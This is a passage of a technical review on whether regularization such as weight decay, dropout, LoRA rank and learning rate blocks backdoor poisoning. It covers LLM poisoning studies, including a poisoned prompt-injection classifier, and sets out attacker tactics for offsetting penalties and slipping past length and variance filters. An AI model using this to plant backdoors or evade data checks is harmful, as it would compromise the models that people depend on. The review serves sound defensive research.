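$$\min_{BA=\Delta W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\right)=\sum_j s_j$$

where the s_j are the singular values of the update, meaning its strengths along separate directions. Ridge on the full matrix charges for the squares of these strengths, so a weak direction costs almost nothing and survives in shrunken form. A charge in proportion to the strength itself can remove weak directions completely. If a rare trigger had a weak direction of its own, heavy decay on A and B might delete it. This is a derivation for an ordinary ridge penalty, which AdamW only approximates, and it still needs an experiment.

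The low dropout rates common in LoRA should have little effect on the learning of backdoor triggers. Under the linear dropout formula, a trigger carried by a single input keeps 90% of its full output at a dropout rate of 0.1.

### Learning the task before the trigger

The most direct evidence that limits on training can stop a language model from learning a trigger comes from a 2022 paper by Zhu, Qin and colleagues, *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text model with about 125 million weights, on poisoned classification datasets of film-review sentences (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and hate speech. One attack inserted meaningless strings such as "cf" and "mn" into sentences. Another rewrote whole sentences in a particular grammatical form, which served as the trigger.

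They found that the model learned the task first and the trigger later. They call the first stage moderate-fitting and tried to keep the model there by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or reducing what they call model capacity. This worked very well against the inserted strings. In one test on film reviews, limiting capacity cut attack success from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. The remaining success rate is close to the model's ordinary error rate of about 6%.

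The same measures did less against two other triggers on the film reviews, a fixed sentence added to the text and a rewrite in biblical style:

| Setting | Clean accuracy (sentence) | Attack success (sentence) | Clean accuracy (style) | Attack success (style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck 32 | 94.6% | 100% | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| Bottleneck 1 | 92.8% | 42.2% | 91.4% | 60.9% |
| 10 epochs | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 86.2% |
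| 1 epoch | 90.8% | 35.2% | 93.8% | 61.8% |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.8% | 100% | 94.2% | 86.2% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.6% | 60.8% | 91.8% | 42.2% |

Part of what remains in the last column may be ordinary error, since a clean model probably misreads some sentences in biblical style too.

The "bottleneck" in the table is the capacity limit, and it may not limit capacity at all. Zhu and colleagues string all the trainable numbers of a LoRA or similar method into one long vector V. A small network then generates V from d bottleneck values h:

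$$V_j=\sum_{k=1}^{d}P_{jk}\,h_k$$

Training adjusts P as well as h. Even at d = 1, P has a separate trainable number for every entry of V, so the network can still produce any V. But a narrow bottleneck slows learning. An optimizer such as Adam moves each entry of P by roughly η per step, so V_j moves by up to η times the sum of the |h_k|, which grows with d. A narrow bottleneck therefore acts much like a low learning rate, which would explain why the three measures give such similar results. It also fits another finding of Zhu and colleagues, that ordinary LoRA without the bottleneck did not defend well.

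On the film reviews with the bottleneck at 1, raising the poison fraction from 2.5% to 12.5%, or from about 170 poisoned sentences to about 870, raised the success rate of the inserted strings only from 10.2% to 14.5%. The bottleneck therefore seems to do more than slightly shift the curve of success rate against poison fraction, although the curve could still rise beyond 12.5%. The grammatical trigger's success rate rose more, from 42.1% at 10% poison to 65.9% at 20%, so an attacker using that trigger can partly make up for the bottleneck with more poison.

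### When the gap closes

The defence depends on a period when the model has learned the task but not the trigger, and in several tests that period was shorter or absent. With the grammatical trigger on AG News, cutting the epochs or the learning rate hardly lowered attack success. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changes news texts so much that the trigger becomes easy to learn. They also fine-tuned VGG16, an image network, on poisoned CIFAR-10 photographs. With a low learning rate, the network learned a patch trigger later, but neither a lower rate nor fewer epochs stopped it from learning a pattern blended over the whole image.

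Pretraining matters too. In the *BackdoorBench* runs on CIFAR-10, loss fell on triggered images before clean ones, the opposite order. The VGG16 in the later test, like Cinà and colleagues' networks, was pretrained on ImageNet, which gave it a head start on the clean task. Pretraining probably explains much of the effect in language models as well.

Limits of this kind also keep a model from learning rare things that its owner wants it to learn. Zhu and colleagues mixed 464 news examples into 6,920 film-review sentences and trained one model on both tasks. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy on film reviews from 94.6% to 92.2% and on news from 95.4% to 71.2%. An owner who checks only average accuracy could miss a loss like this.

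Zhu and colleagues tested text classifiers much smaller than current chat models and reported no error bars. Newer studies have not repeated the bottleneck method, but they have tested LoRA's rank, which limits the weight changes that training can make.

### Does a lower rank resist the trigger?

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT-large, an older text model, across six two-class tasks. LoRA did up to 30% better on triggered inputs, though the two methods were about equal on one task. As the rank rose from 4 to 512, performance on clean inputs stayed stable, while performance on triggered inputs fell. Low rank was a disadvantage when labels were flipped at random without any trigger, as LoRA then lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning.

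Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one input changes the output for another. In full fine-tuning, a layer's direct contribution to the similarity of two inputs is h(x)ᵀh(x′), where h is the signal entering the layer. Under LoRA it becomes h(x)ᵀAᵀA h(x′), where A is a LoRA matrix at its random starting values. They argue that this makes the model smoother and less able to learn triggers.

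Averaged over random starts, however, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix. With LoRA's usual starting values and n inputs to the layer, the multiple is r/(3n). For rank 8 and BERT-large's 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.3%, or about 1% after multiplying by LoRA's scaling constant. On average, then, LoRA slows the learning of the task and the trigger alike, which is why people give it a higher learning rate. Liang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low ranks and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for high ranks and full fine-tuning, so their comparison changes both rank and learning rate.

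LoRA's advantage was smaller on a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, which was fine-tuned with 2% poisoned data so that a trigger would make it answer harmful requests. Three attacks succeeded 90.9%, 92.9% and 86.9% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 84.8%, 88.9% and 84.8% after LoRA. All six rates are multiples of 1/99, which suggests 99 test prompts. The gaps would then be six, four and two prompts, too few to distinguish from chance in any single comparison.

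A shift in the poison-fraction curve would produce this pattern, with a large gap where the curve is steep and a small one near the plateau. Lelle has the poison counts to check this for one small task. The model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, learned to classify prompts as malicious ("injection") or benign from 546 clean examples. Lelle added malicious prompts that began with a fake reference to an internet standard and carried the label "benign". With rank 16, the results were:

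| Poisoned examples | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 18 | 45.6% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

Each of the middle four rows is an average of three runs. The runs varied widely on the steep part of the curve, with a standard deviation of 17 points at 20 examples.

Lelle then repeated the 25-example attack at other ranks. It succeeded 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at rank 32, with clean accuracy between 95.4% and 96.3% at ranks 8, 16 and 32. The rank-16 model reached 52.8% with about 19 poisoned examples, so halving the rank raised the number needed for that success rate by about a third.

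Lelle suggests that a low rank may also limit the highest success an attacker can reach. Testing at a single poison count cannot distinguish a lower maximum from a shifted curve. Ranks 16 and 32 look identical at 25 examples because both attacks have reached their maximum. The comparison does not completely isolate rank, because the scaling constant a stayed at 16, so the factor a/r in LoRA's formula fell from 2 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 32.

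Changing the model or the trigger phrase affected attack success more than changing the rank did. With the same data and rank 16, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights reached 58% attack success with five poisoned examples and close to 100% with 15. On the smaller model, a different trigger phrase made of common English words reached only 79% with 25. A model owner who chose rank 8 because it halved the success of one attack could lose that benefit by moving to a larger model.

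### A number of documents or a share of the data?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained language models on poisoned data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the researchers trained each on about 20 tokens per weight. Each poisoned document contained a short trigger string followed by random gibberish. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the data and trained three models per setting, 72 in all. They judged an attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) by more than 50.

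The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Applying the smallest model's percentage to the largest would therefore overestimate the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of about 22.

Data and model size grew together in these runs, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples could have offset any dilution of the poison by more clean data. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data. The number of poisoned documents again determined the outcome. Carlini and Terzis had found something similar for image-caption models, but only above a certain number of poisoned images.

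In the kernel model, whether an attacker needs a fixed count or a fixed fraction of poisoned examples depends on how the penalty scales with the data. When a language model is pretrained in one pass, a fixed count may be enough because each poisoned document changes the weights once, by an amount that depends on the batch and the learning rate, not on how many other documents exist. A larger dataset only adds steps in which that change can fade.

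Weight decay is one reason the effect of poisoned documents fades. With a learning rate η and a decay d, a weight that gets no other updates loses most of its value over about 1/(ηd) steps. At η = 0.0001 and d = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps, comparable to a whole pretraining run. If the decay were ten times stronger, only documents from roughly the last 10,000 steps would still have much effect, so the attacker might need to poison a steady fraction of the data instead of a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues did not vary weight decay, so this remains a prediction.

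The number of poisoned samples needed is not always 250 either. In a separate test, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained more of them, perhaps because it then took fewer training steps on poisoned data. When every sample in a batch was poisoned, it needed about four batches of 1,024 samples.

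### The learning rate sets the price

Fine-tuning gave the same picture. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their fitted formula for attack success, with m poisoned examples out of n, is

$$\text{attack success} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\,m}}$$

By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000, so the poisoned fraction falls from 3% to 0.034%. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they measured that a language-switching attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for 80% success, again with little effect from the amount of clean data. Their formula for that model gives only 32 to 37, so these fits are rough.

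The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of data. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned ones for 80% attack success at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 at the lowest rate, which was 16 times smaller. The Llama model also needed more poison at lower rates, but across a range of them its attack success still levelled off at the same high level once there was enough poison. Zhu and colleagues could get a stronger result at a single poison level because the model barely finished learning the task at their lowest rates.

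The timing of the poison also matters. When the Llama model's learning rate fell to zero during training, poisoned examples placed at the end had little effect. With a constant learning rate, 100 poisoned examples at the end planted a backdoor, but 20 did not. Placing 20 at the beginning did plant one, and the clean training that followed did not completely remove it. Training on about 100,000 further clean examples brought attack success close to zero.

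### When the starting model already has a backdoor

So far the poison has been in the owner's training data. If the downloaded model already contains a backdoor, small updates become a disadvantage. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned such models on clean film reviews. With a fixed sentence as the trigger in a LLaMA model, attack success was 14.19% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA. Full fine-tuning removed the backdoor less reliably from BERT, where the same trigger still worked 68% of the time. In these tests, the attacker had planted the backdoor using a different set of film reviews from the owner's. When both used the same dataset, attack success on LLaMA was still 99.67% after full fine-tuning.

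They varied only LoRA's learning rate and two sizes in P-tuning, a method that trains a few artificial input tokens and a small encoder. They did not vary weight decay or dropout, so their conclusion that settings other than the learning rate might matter little has weak support for those two.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) addresses the same problem with a regularized form of LoRA that combines dropout at 0.1 with a penalty on sensitivity to triggers, so the overall result does not isolate the effect of dropout.

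### Decay and dropout remain untested

No published study seems to have varied LoRA dropout or weight decay when fine-tuning on poisoned data, or varied dropout or weight decay during poisoned pretraining. Lelle fixed dropout at 0 and weight decay at 0.01 throughout. Even the rank result lacks the full grid of ranks and poison counts that would show whether the plateau moves.

The most interesting open question is how weight decay during pretraining affects backdoors. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that heavier decay during pretraining makes a model gain more from later fine-tuning, sometimes even when the model is worse before fine-tuning. Heavier decay also reduced overfitting to the pretraining data. Neither result concerns poisoned data, but less overfitting might make a trigger in the pretraining data harder to learn. The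 same model might then need fewer poisoned examples to learn a trigger in fine-tuning, because it adapts more readily.

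## How can an attacker make up for strong regularization?

An attacker can make up for a heavier ridge penalty by poisoning more examples or by using a stronger trigger in the training data. In linear models, whether the backdoor is learned depends on the number of poisoned examples times the square of the trigger strength, so if the penalty becomes a hundred times heavier, the attacker can keep the same number of examples and make the trigger ten times stronger. But a stronger trigger makes the poisoned examples look less like clean data, and if the trigger has to stay small at test time, training with too strong a trigger weakens the attack.

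### A backdoor from one example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attacker never sees the clean data but knows the learning algorithm and its regularization setting, the number of clean examples n, a limit R on each example's vector length, and a limit B on how far any clean score lies from zero.

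The victim trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which is the loss of a support vector machine:

$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\, w^\top x_i)$$

An example adds nothing to the loss once its score is at least 1 on the correct side of zero. A small C means a heavy penalty. If the loss is an average over n examples and the penalty is ½λ‖w‖², then C = 1/(nλ).

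The attacker picks a random direction and submits one example $x_p$ of length r in that direction, labelled +1. This example is pure noise and contains no real image. At test time the attacker adds B times $x_p$ to any input they want the model to label +1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that training has finished and the poison's score is still below 1. Move the weights a tiny step ε in the direction of $x_p$. The penalty rises by less than ε, and the loss on the poison falls by εCr². The loss on the clean examples can rise too, because they may overlap slightly with $x_p$. If the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and every clean example is at most τ, that rise is at most εCnτRr. When the poison is long enough, the fall is larger than the two rises together, so the step improves the objective and training had not finished after all. The required length is

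$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right)$$

The trained classifier therefore gives the poison a score of at least 1. Adding B copies of the poison to an input raises its score by at least B. No clean input scores below −B, so every triggered input scores at least zero.

A random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given image, which keeps τ small. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and 50,000 images, a τ of about 0.09 holds for all the images at once with 95% probability. Even so, nτR is about 4,400 times the length of the longest clean image. The formula covers the worst case, in which every clean example counteracts the poison as much as its overlap allows. At these sizes, the penalty term 4/C hardly affects the result.

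Much shorter poisons work in practice. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear models and small neural networks on seven datasets, with C = 1 for the linear models. On all the classification tasks, one poison made the model give the attacker's label to every triggered test input, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image, but the test-time patch was about four times that length, too long for ordinary pixel values to represent. With 50,000 images, C = 1 corresponds to a λ of 0.00002, so the experiments do not show how a strong penalty affects the attack.

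Their theorem for networks covers wide, bias-free networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. It leaves out the penalty, so it gives no information about weight decay.

### Strength in place of numbers

The penalty matters most when the clean data does not use the poison's direction at all. The overlap is then zero and the required length reduces to

$$r > \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}} = \sqrt{n\lambda}$$

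A hundredfold heavier penalty makes the one example ten times longer. It does not increase the number of examples.

The same calculation with m identical poisons gives them a score of mCr², up to a maximum of 1. The attacker reaches that maximum when

$$m\,r^2 \ge n\lambda$$

This is the condition from the ridge formula mα²/(nλ + mα²), where the poisons reach half of their full influence at mα² = nλ. With the squared loss, the score never quite reaches the target, so the poison has to be longer. Peinemann and colleagues give the length needed for any permitted error, and coming within 10% of a target of 1 requires r = 3/√C. Tripling the length has the same effect as using nine times as many examples, and in the kernel model, going from half to 90% of full influence also takes nine times as many.

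For 50,000 training examples and an unused direction, the rule gives these trigger strengths:

| λ | 1 poison | 100 poisons | 2,500 poisons (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 224 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2,236 | 224 | 45 |

Peinemann and colleagues prove that if the trigger lies in a direction the clean data doesn't use, the poisoned linear model also gives every clean input the same prediction as the model trained without the poison. To test this, they added an extra input value to their datasets that was 0 in every clean example. On 100 test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions matched to two decimal places. Checking clean accuracy therefore can't reveal such an attack, whatever the regularization penalty.

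### When the test trigger has a fixed size

The one-poison attacker can enlarge the test-time trigger along with the training one, but many attackers can't. For example, a sticker on a stop sign is limited in size, although the attacker can make the sticker in the training images as bold as they like. Flynn and colleagues study this case and prove that the trigger weight grows with the training strength up to a point and then falls.

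Training pushes the model toward a particular score on each poisoned example. If the trigger is ten times stronger during training, a weight about ten times smaller gives the same score, so the model responds only weakly to the small trigger used at test time.

In the two-weight model, the trigger weight has a numerator proportional to α and a denominator that grows with α². It is largest at

$$\alpha_\star^2 = \frac{(1+\lambda+S^2)(1+\lambda)}{\varphi\,\big[1+\lambda+(1-\varphi)S^2\big]}$$

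With S = 2 and 5% poison, the peak is at a strength of 4.6 when λ = 0, 6.4 when λ = 1, 15 when λ = 10 and 45 when λ = 100. These values are close to √((1 + λ)/φ), so the poison count times the squared strength is about n(1 + λ) at the peak. This is the rule for an unused direction, with λ replaced by λ plus the noise variance of 1.

Attack success depends on the ratio of the trigger weight to the class weight. This ratio peaks at a slightly lower strength, 4.4 for λ = 0 and 14.4 for λ = 10. The next table gives success rates calculated from the formulas when the test trigger stays at strength 5 and the attacker varies the training strength. Like the earlier worked example, it assumes unlimited data and no intercept.

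| λ | Training strength 5 | Training strength 15 | Training strength 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 28% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 86% |

When the training trigger matches the test trigger (first column), a heavier penalty protects the model as before. An attacker can undo much of that protection by adjusting the strength of the training trigger. At λ = 10, tripling the strength raises attack success from 18% to 39%. At λ = 100, a trigger nine times stronger raises it from 11% to 86%, more than the attacker could get without any penalty, and clean accuracy is still about 95%.

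A very heavy penalty helps this attacker because the classifier then does little more than compare an input with the average of the labelled training inputs. Every increase in training strength moves that average further along the trigger. The correction that normally shrinks the trigger weight starts only when φα² is comparable to λ. In this example, if the attacker always uses the best training strength, success is lowest at a ridge penalty of λ ≈ 6.6, where it is 38%.

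When the penalty is light, training with too strong a trigger greatly reduces the attack's success. Without a penalty, a training strength of 45 gives 6.8% success, and raising the poison from 5% to 20% of the data increases that only to 7.0%. The mismatch between the training and test triggers lowers the level at which success plateaus as the poison fraction grows, and more examples of the same kind don't raise it. To avoid overshooting, the attacker has to know roughly how heavy the victim's penalty is.

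Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in attack success when they trained ResNet-18 networks to separate CIFAR-10 airplanes from automobiles, with a 2 × 2 corner patch on 5% of the images. They varied the trigger strength in training from 0 to 1.5, kept it at 0.5 at test time, and repeated each setting 25 times. Clean accuracy rose with training strength, because poisoned images with a strong trigger are easy to fit and interfere less with the clean task. Logistic regression on the same two classes behaved similarly. Every network run used a weight decay of 0.0005 and every logistic run a ridge penalty of 0.0001, so the experiments did not test the prediction that the peak shifts with λ.

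### Directions where clean data barely vary

In the ridge models above, a trigger of a given strength does the most damage in the direction where the clean data varies least. Variation in the clean data along the trigger's direction limits the weight the model learns for the trigger, and at test time it adds noise to the score that partly masks the trigger's effect.

Flynn and colleagues proved this for linear models and also tested it on the ResNet-18 networks. They placed triggers of equal strength along 20 directions, from the least variable to the most variable, and the triggers in low-variance directions worked best.

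Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They call an attack successful if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as the errors of a model trained on clean data. For Gaussian data and a fixed poison fraction, they prove that the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean data varies least. The trigger's squared strength must then grow in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size, because a weak trigger leaves poisoned examples among clean ones with a different label, and the model cannot fit both. If the clean data does not vary in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction works.

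That last result applies to learners whose error keeps falling as they get more data. With a fixed ridge penalty λ, the poisons reach half of their influence only when φα² is about as large as λ, even if the trigger lies in an unused direction. So imperceptible triggers again need a minimum strength.

The penalty also raises the best training strength more along low-variance directions. With S = 2 and 5% poison, the best strength without a penalty is 1.4 along a direction with variance 0.1 and 4.6 along one with variance 1. At λ = 10, these rise to 14.3 and 14.9. An attacker who relied on a faint trigger therefore has to make it about ten times stronger, compared with about three times for a trigger along the higher-variance direction.

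Wang and colleagues also varied the brightness of a square patch for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255 increased the share of triggered images that got the attacker's label from 87% to 99%, and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%. They used the same patch in training and testing, so a stronger trigger was better. This fits Cinà and colleagues' finding that stronger triggers shrink the safe region.

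### What the extra strength costs in visibility

The penalty roughly fixes the total squared strength mα² that the attacker has to plant. The attacker can concentrate it in one example or spread it across thousands, and each choice exposes the attack to a different kind of check.

An attacker can use one long poisoned example, but a defender can find it by length alone. At λ = 1 and n = 50,000, one poisoned example in an unused direction needs a length of 224, but an image with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of at most 55.

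An attacker can use many examples with a moderately strong trigger, since a very strong trigger makes inputs unusually long and easy to detect. Suppose that clean inputs have 3,072 independent values with variance 1, so their squared lengths have a standard deviation of about 78. A trigger of strength α adds about α² to the squared length, which is 0.3 standard deviations at strength 5, 2.9 at strength 15 and 26 at strength 45. A filter on length would miss the first, might catch the second and would easily catch the third. Because the trigger strength grows with the square root of λ, the added squared length grows in proportion to λ.

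A filter on length limits how strong the trigger can be, but the attacker can still use any strength below that limit. If the filter removed everything more than four standard deviations above the average length, the trigger strength could be at most about 17.7. At λ = 100, this would lower attack success from 86% to about 60%.

**Many examples with a faint trigger.** No single example stands out, but together they add about φα² to the variance along the trigger. At the best training strength, φα² is about 1 + λ, however many examples share that total. With λ = 10, the variance along the trigger would be about 12 times its natural value, and in this model a search for the directions of greatest variance would find it. The search is harder with real images, because a few broad patterns of light and dark vary far more than anything else. A trigger in a corner that normally varies little can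 multiply the variance there many times, and the result can still be small in comparison. The defender would have to rescale the data first, so that every direction starts with the same variance.

A defender can look for a backdoor in the trained model as well as in the data, by measuring how sharply the model's loss curves when the input changes. For kernel regression, *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* proves that poisons clustered together create a spike in this curvature whose size grows with the square of the attack's effect, so a stronger attack is easier to detect. With nonlinear kernels, however, the attack can keep its effect while the extra curvature vanishes if a triggered input is a near-copy of the poisons. An RBF kernel, for example, is flat at distance zero, so the model's score hardly changes around the poisons even though they have changed its value. In experiments on linear models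 and convolutional networks, the backdoor also started to work before the curvature revealed it.

### Limits on inputs and gradients

Peinemann and colleagues prove that an attack is possible against a defender who trains on unfiltered data. They say they did not study outlier filters or other ways to detect the poison.

Limiting the size of inputs changes the attacker's options much more than a penalty alone does. If no training example can have a squared length above T, the rule mr² ≥ nλ becomes

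$$m \ge \frac{n\lambda}{T}$$

and the poison count again grows in proportion to the penalty. A 3 × 3 patch on a colour image changes 27 values. If each can change by at most 1, then T = 27, and with 50,000 images the attacker needs about 19 poisons at λ = 0.01 and about 1,850 at λ = 1. This assumes an unused direction and a target score of 1, so the numbers show the scaling and are not a prediction for a real classifier. Neither measure does this alone. Without a penalty, nλ is zero and the limit on inputs has nothing to multiply, and without a limit the attacker pays for the penalty in strength.

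*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that an attacker who knows the clean data and can submit an example of any size can make linear or logistic regression learn any weights with one poisoned example. The attacker computes the total gradient of the clean examples at the desired weights and submits an example whose gradient is equal and opposite. Training stops at those weights because the gradients cancel. Adding a regularizer to the loss does not prevent this, since the poisoned example can cancel the regularizer's gradient too. Hoang notes that limiting the size of the inputs does prevent it.

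A defender can instead limit the pull of each example, either by clipping its gradient or by replacing the average gradient with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. This removes the benefit of a long example, because its extra length no longer counts. Hoang proves that it can still fail in high dimensions. With D weights, H honest examples and P poisons, the attacker can choose any weights and make them a resting point of training if

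$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

When the number of weights D is large, the gradients of honest examples point in almost random directions, so they largely cancel out. A modest number of coordinated poisons can then outweigh them. With one poison per 100 honest examples, the condition for this holds from about 1.7 million weights upward.

For linear regression with the geometric median, the attacker can draw the poisons' inputs from the same distribution as the honest inputs and label them with the predictions of the model they want. A filter that checks only inputs cannot distinguish the poisons from honest data. This attack needs more poisons than the one-poison attack, which uses a single poison that stands out.

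The theorem requires at least 6,272 D ln D honest examples, which is about 45 million for the smallest D it covers (1,024) and about 150 billion for 1.7 million weights. It shows only that training would stay at the attacker's weights once it got there, not that it would get there from an ordinary start. It also requires inputs that are spread equally in all directions, which real images are not. Hoang concludes that reducing the number of input dimensions can make a model safer, but in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), models with fewer dimensions also fit the clean task less well.

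## Can a defender choose the right strength without knowing the trigger?

A defender who knew the trigger could plant it in their own data, train with several penalty strengths and keep one that blocks it. Without that knowledge, the usual way of choosing λ gives almost no guidance, and the alternatives require the defender to guess what an attacker would do. A penalty strong enough to block a trigger can also stop the model from learning from rare but genuine examples.

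### What a validation set can show

Because a backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data is nearly blind to it.

In the two-weight model, a penalty can greatly reduce attack success while barely changing clean accuracy. Take class distance S = 2, 5% poison and a trigger of strength 5, as before, but let the clean data vary very little along the trigger (variance 0.01 instead of 1). The formulas give an attack success of 99% without a penalty and about 20% at λ = 10. Clean accuracy is 97.7% in both cases. The difference is only 0.04 points, or one image in 2,500, so a defender who compares the two settings on 500 images will see a tie.

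Things get worse when the held-out images come from the same untrusted source as the training data. About 5% of them then carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and a model with a backdoor gets these "right". This table returns to a variance of 1 along the trigger:

| λ | Attack success | Accuracy on trusted held-out data | Accuracy on poisoned held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
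| 1 | 50% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 11% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

A defender validating on poisoned data would choose λ = 0, the worst setting in the table. With trusted data, the defender would choose a heavy penalty, but only because of a 1.4-point difference in accuracy, or seven images out of 500. In a real model, the penalty also changes clean accuracy for reasons unrelated to the poison, and those changes can easily mask a difference that small.

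When several penalties give nearly equal accuracy, some modellers take the heaviest one whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. This rule is close to the advice of Cinà and colleagues to regularize as far as accuracy allows, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger. With 500 trusted images the standard error here is about 0.7 points, and the rule selects λ = 100. But the results in the table are for an attacker who uses the same trigger in training and testing. An attacker who trains with a trigger nine times stronger reaches 86% at λ = 100, so the heaviest penalty that accuracy allows is not always the safest.

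### Using the slope to pick a setting

Cinà and colleagues propose choosing hyperparameters using the backdoor learning slope, which measures how quickly a clean model would start to learn a given trigger. The defender trains one clean model per setting, computes its slope and looks for settings with high accuracy and a low slope. The defender does not need to train a second time on poisoned data.

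For a single trigger, computing the slope instead of training on poisoned data saves only about half the training, but the saving grows with the number of triggers the defender wants to check. For the 50 combinations of λ and γ in the RBF experiments, testing ten triggers directly would take 50 clean runs and 500 poisoned ones. Computing the slopes would take the same 50 clean runs and 500 calculations that each need comparatively little compute.

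The method still needs an assumed trigger. For linear models, theory suggests using the direction in which clean data vary least, but the trigger's size is harder to guess. Cinà and colleagues also use the same trigger for training and testing, so a setting with a low slope may still fail against an attacker who trains with a stronger trigger.

Calculating the slope also requires a model trained on clean data, which a defender may not have. If the training set already contains poison, the calculation measures how easily the model would learn a second backdoor. That may still help rank penalties, but nobody seems to have tested this.

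The proposal mostly fails for deep networks. The slope tracks attack success poorly, and estimating it requires retraining with a small amount of poisoned data, so the proposal no longer saves work.

### Choosing λ while the data are being poisoned

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) studied the choice of λ under attack in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*. The attacker they consider tries to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and plants no trigger. Earlier studies of such attacks fixed λ in advance. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this misjudges the defence, because a defender who tunes λ would choose a different value on poisoned data.

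They write the contest as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{P}\; L(V, w^\star) \qquad \text{where} \qquad w^\star \in \arg\min_w \; L(D \cup P, w) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The inner problem is ordinary training on clean data D and poison P together. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts the poison to raise the loss on a validation set V that contains only trusted examples, while the defender adjusts λ to lower the same loss.

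The algorithm uses gradients because it can't feasibly try every combination of pixel values and regularization strength λ. The attacker starts with copies of training images and flips their labels. The model trains for a few hundred steps, and the algorithm works backwards through those steps to calculate how the final validation loss depends on each poisoned pixel and on λ. It changes the pixels to raise the loss and λ to lower it, then retrains the model and repeats the process well over a hundred times.

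The fuller study, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, used 5,000 training images for each of three two-class tasks: handwritten 0 against 8, trousers against pullovers, and CIFAR-10 airplanes against frogs. Poison replaced up to 1,750 of the images, or 35%, and the results are averages over ten random splits. For logistic regression they compared four ways of setting λ:

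- With no penalty, the attack raised test error sharply.
- With the λ that cross-validation had picked on clean data, the attack was also very effective.
- With a very large fixed λ, error rose only moderately under attack. Without an attack it was higher than for the other models, most clearly on CIFAR-10.
- With λ relearned on the trusted set at each poison level, error without an attack matched that of the unpenalised model, and under heavy poisoning it was close to that of the large fixed λ.

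The relearned λ rose with the poison fraction and then levelled off, so testing at a fixed λ can be misleading. Testing at the value chosen on clean data makes regularization look useless, while testing at a very large value hides how much the penalty degrades the model when there is no attack.

Small neural networks gave similar results, and regularization made a bigger difference there than in logistic regression. When each layer had its own penalty, the relearned penalties grew faster in the later layers, at least until the attack became very strong.

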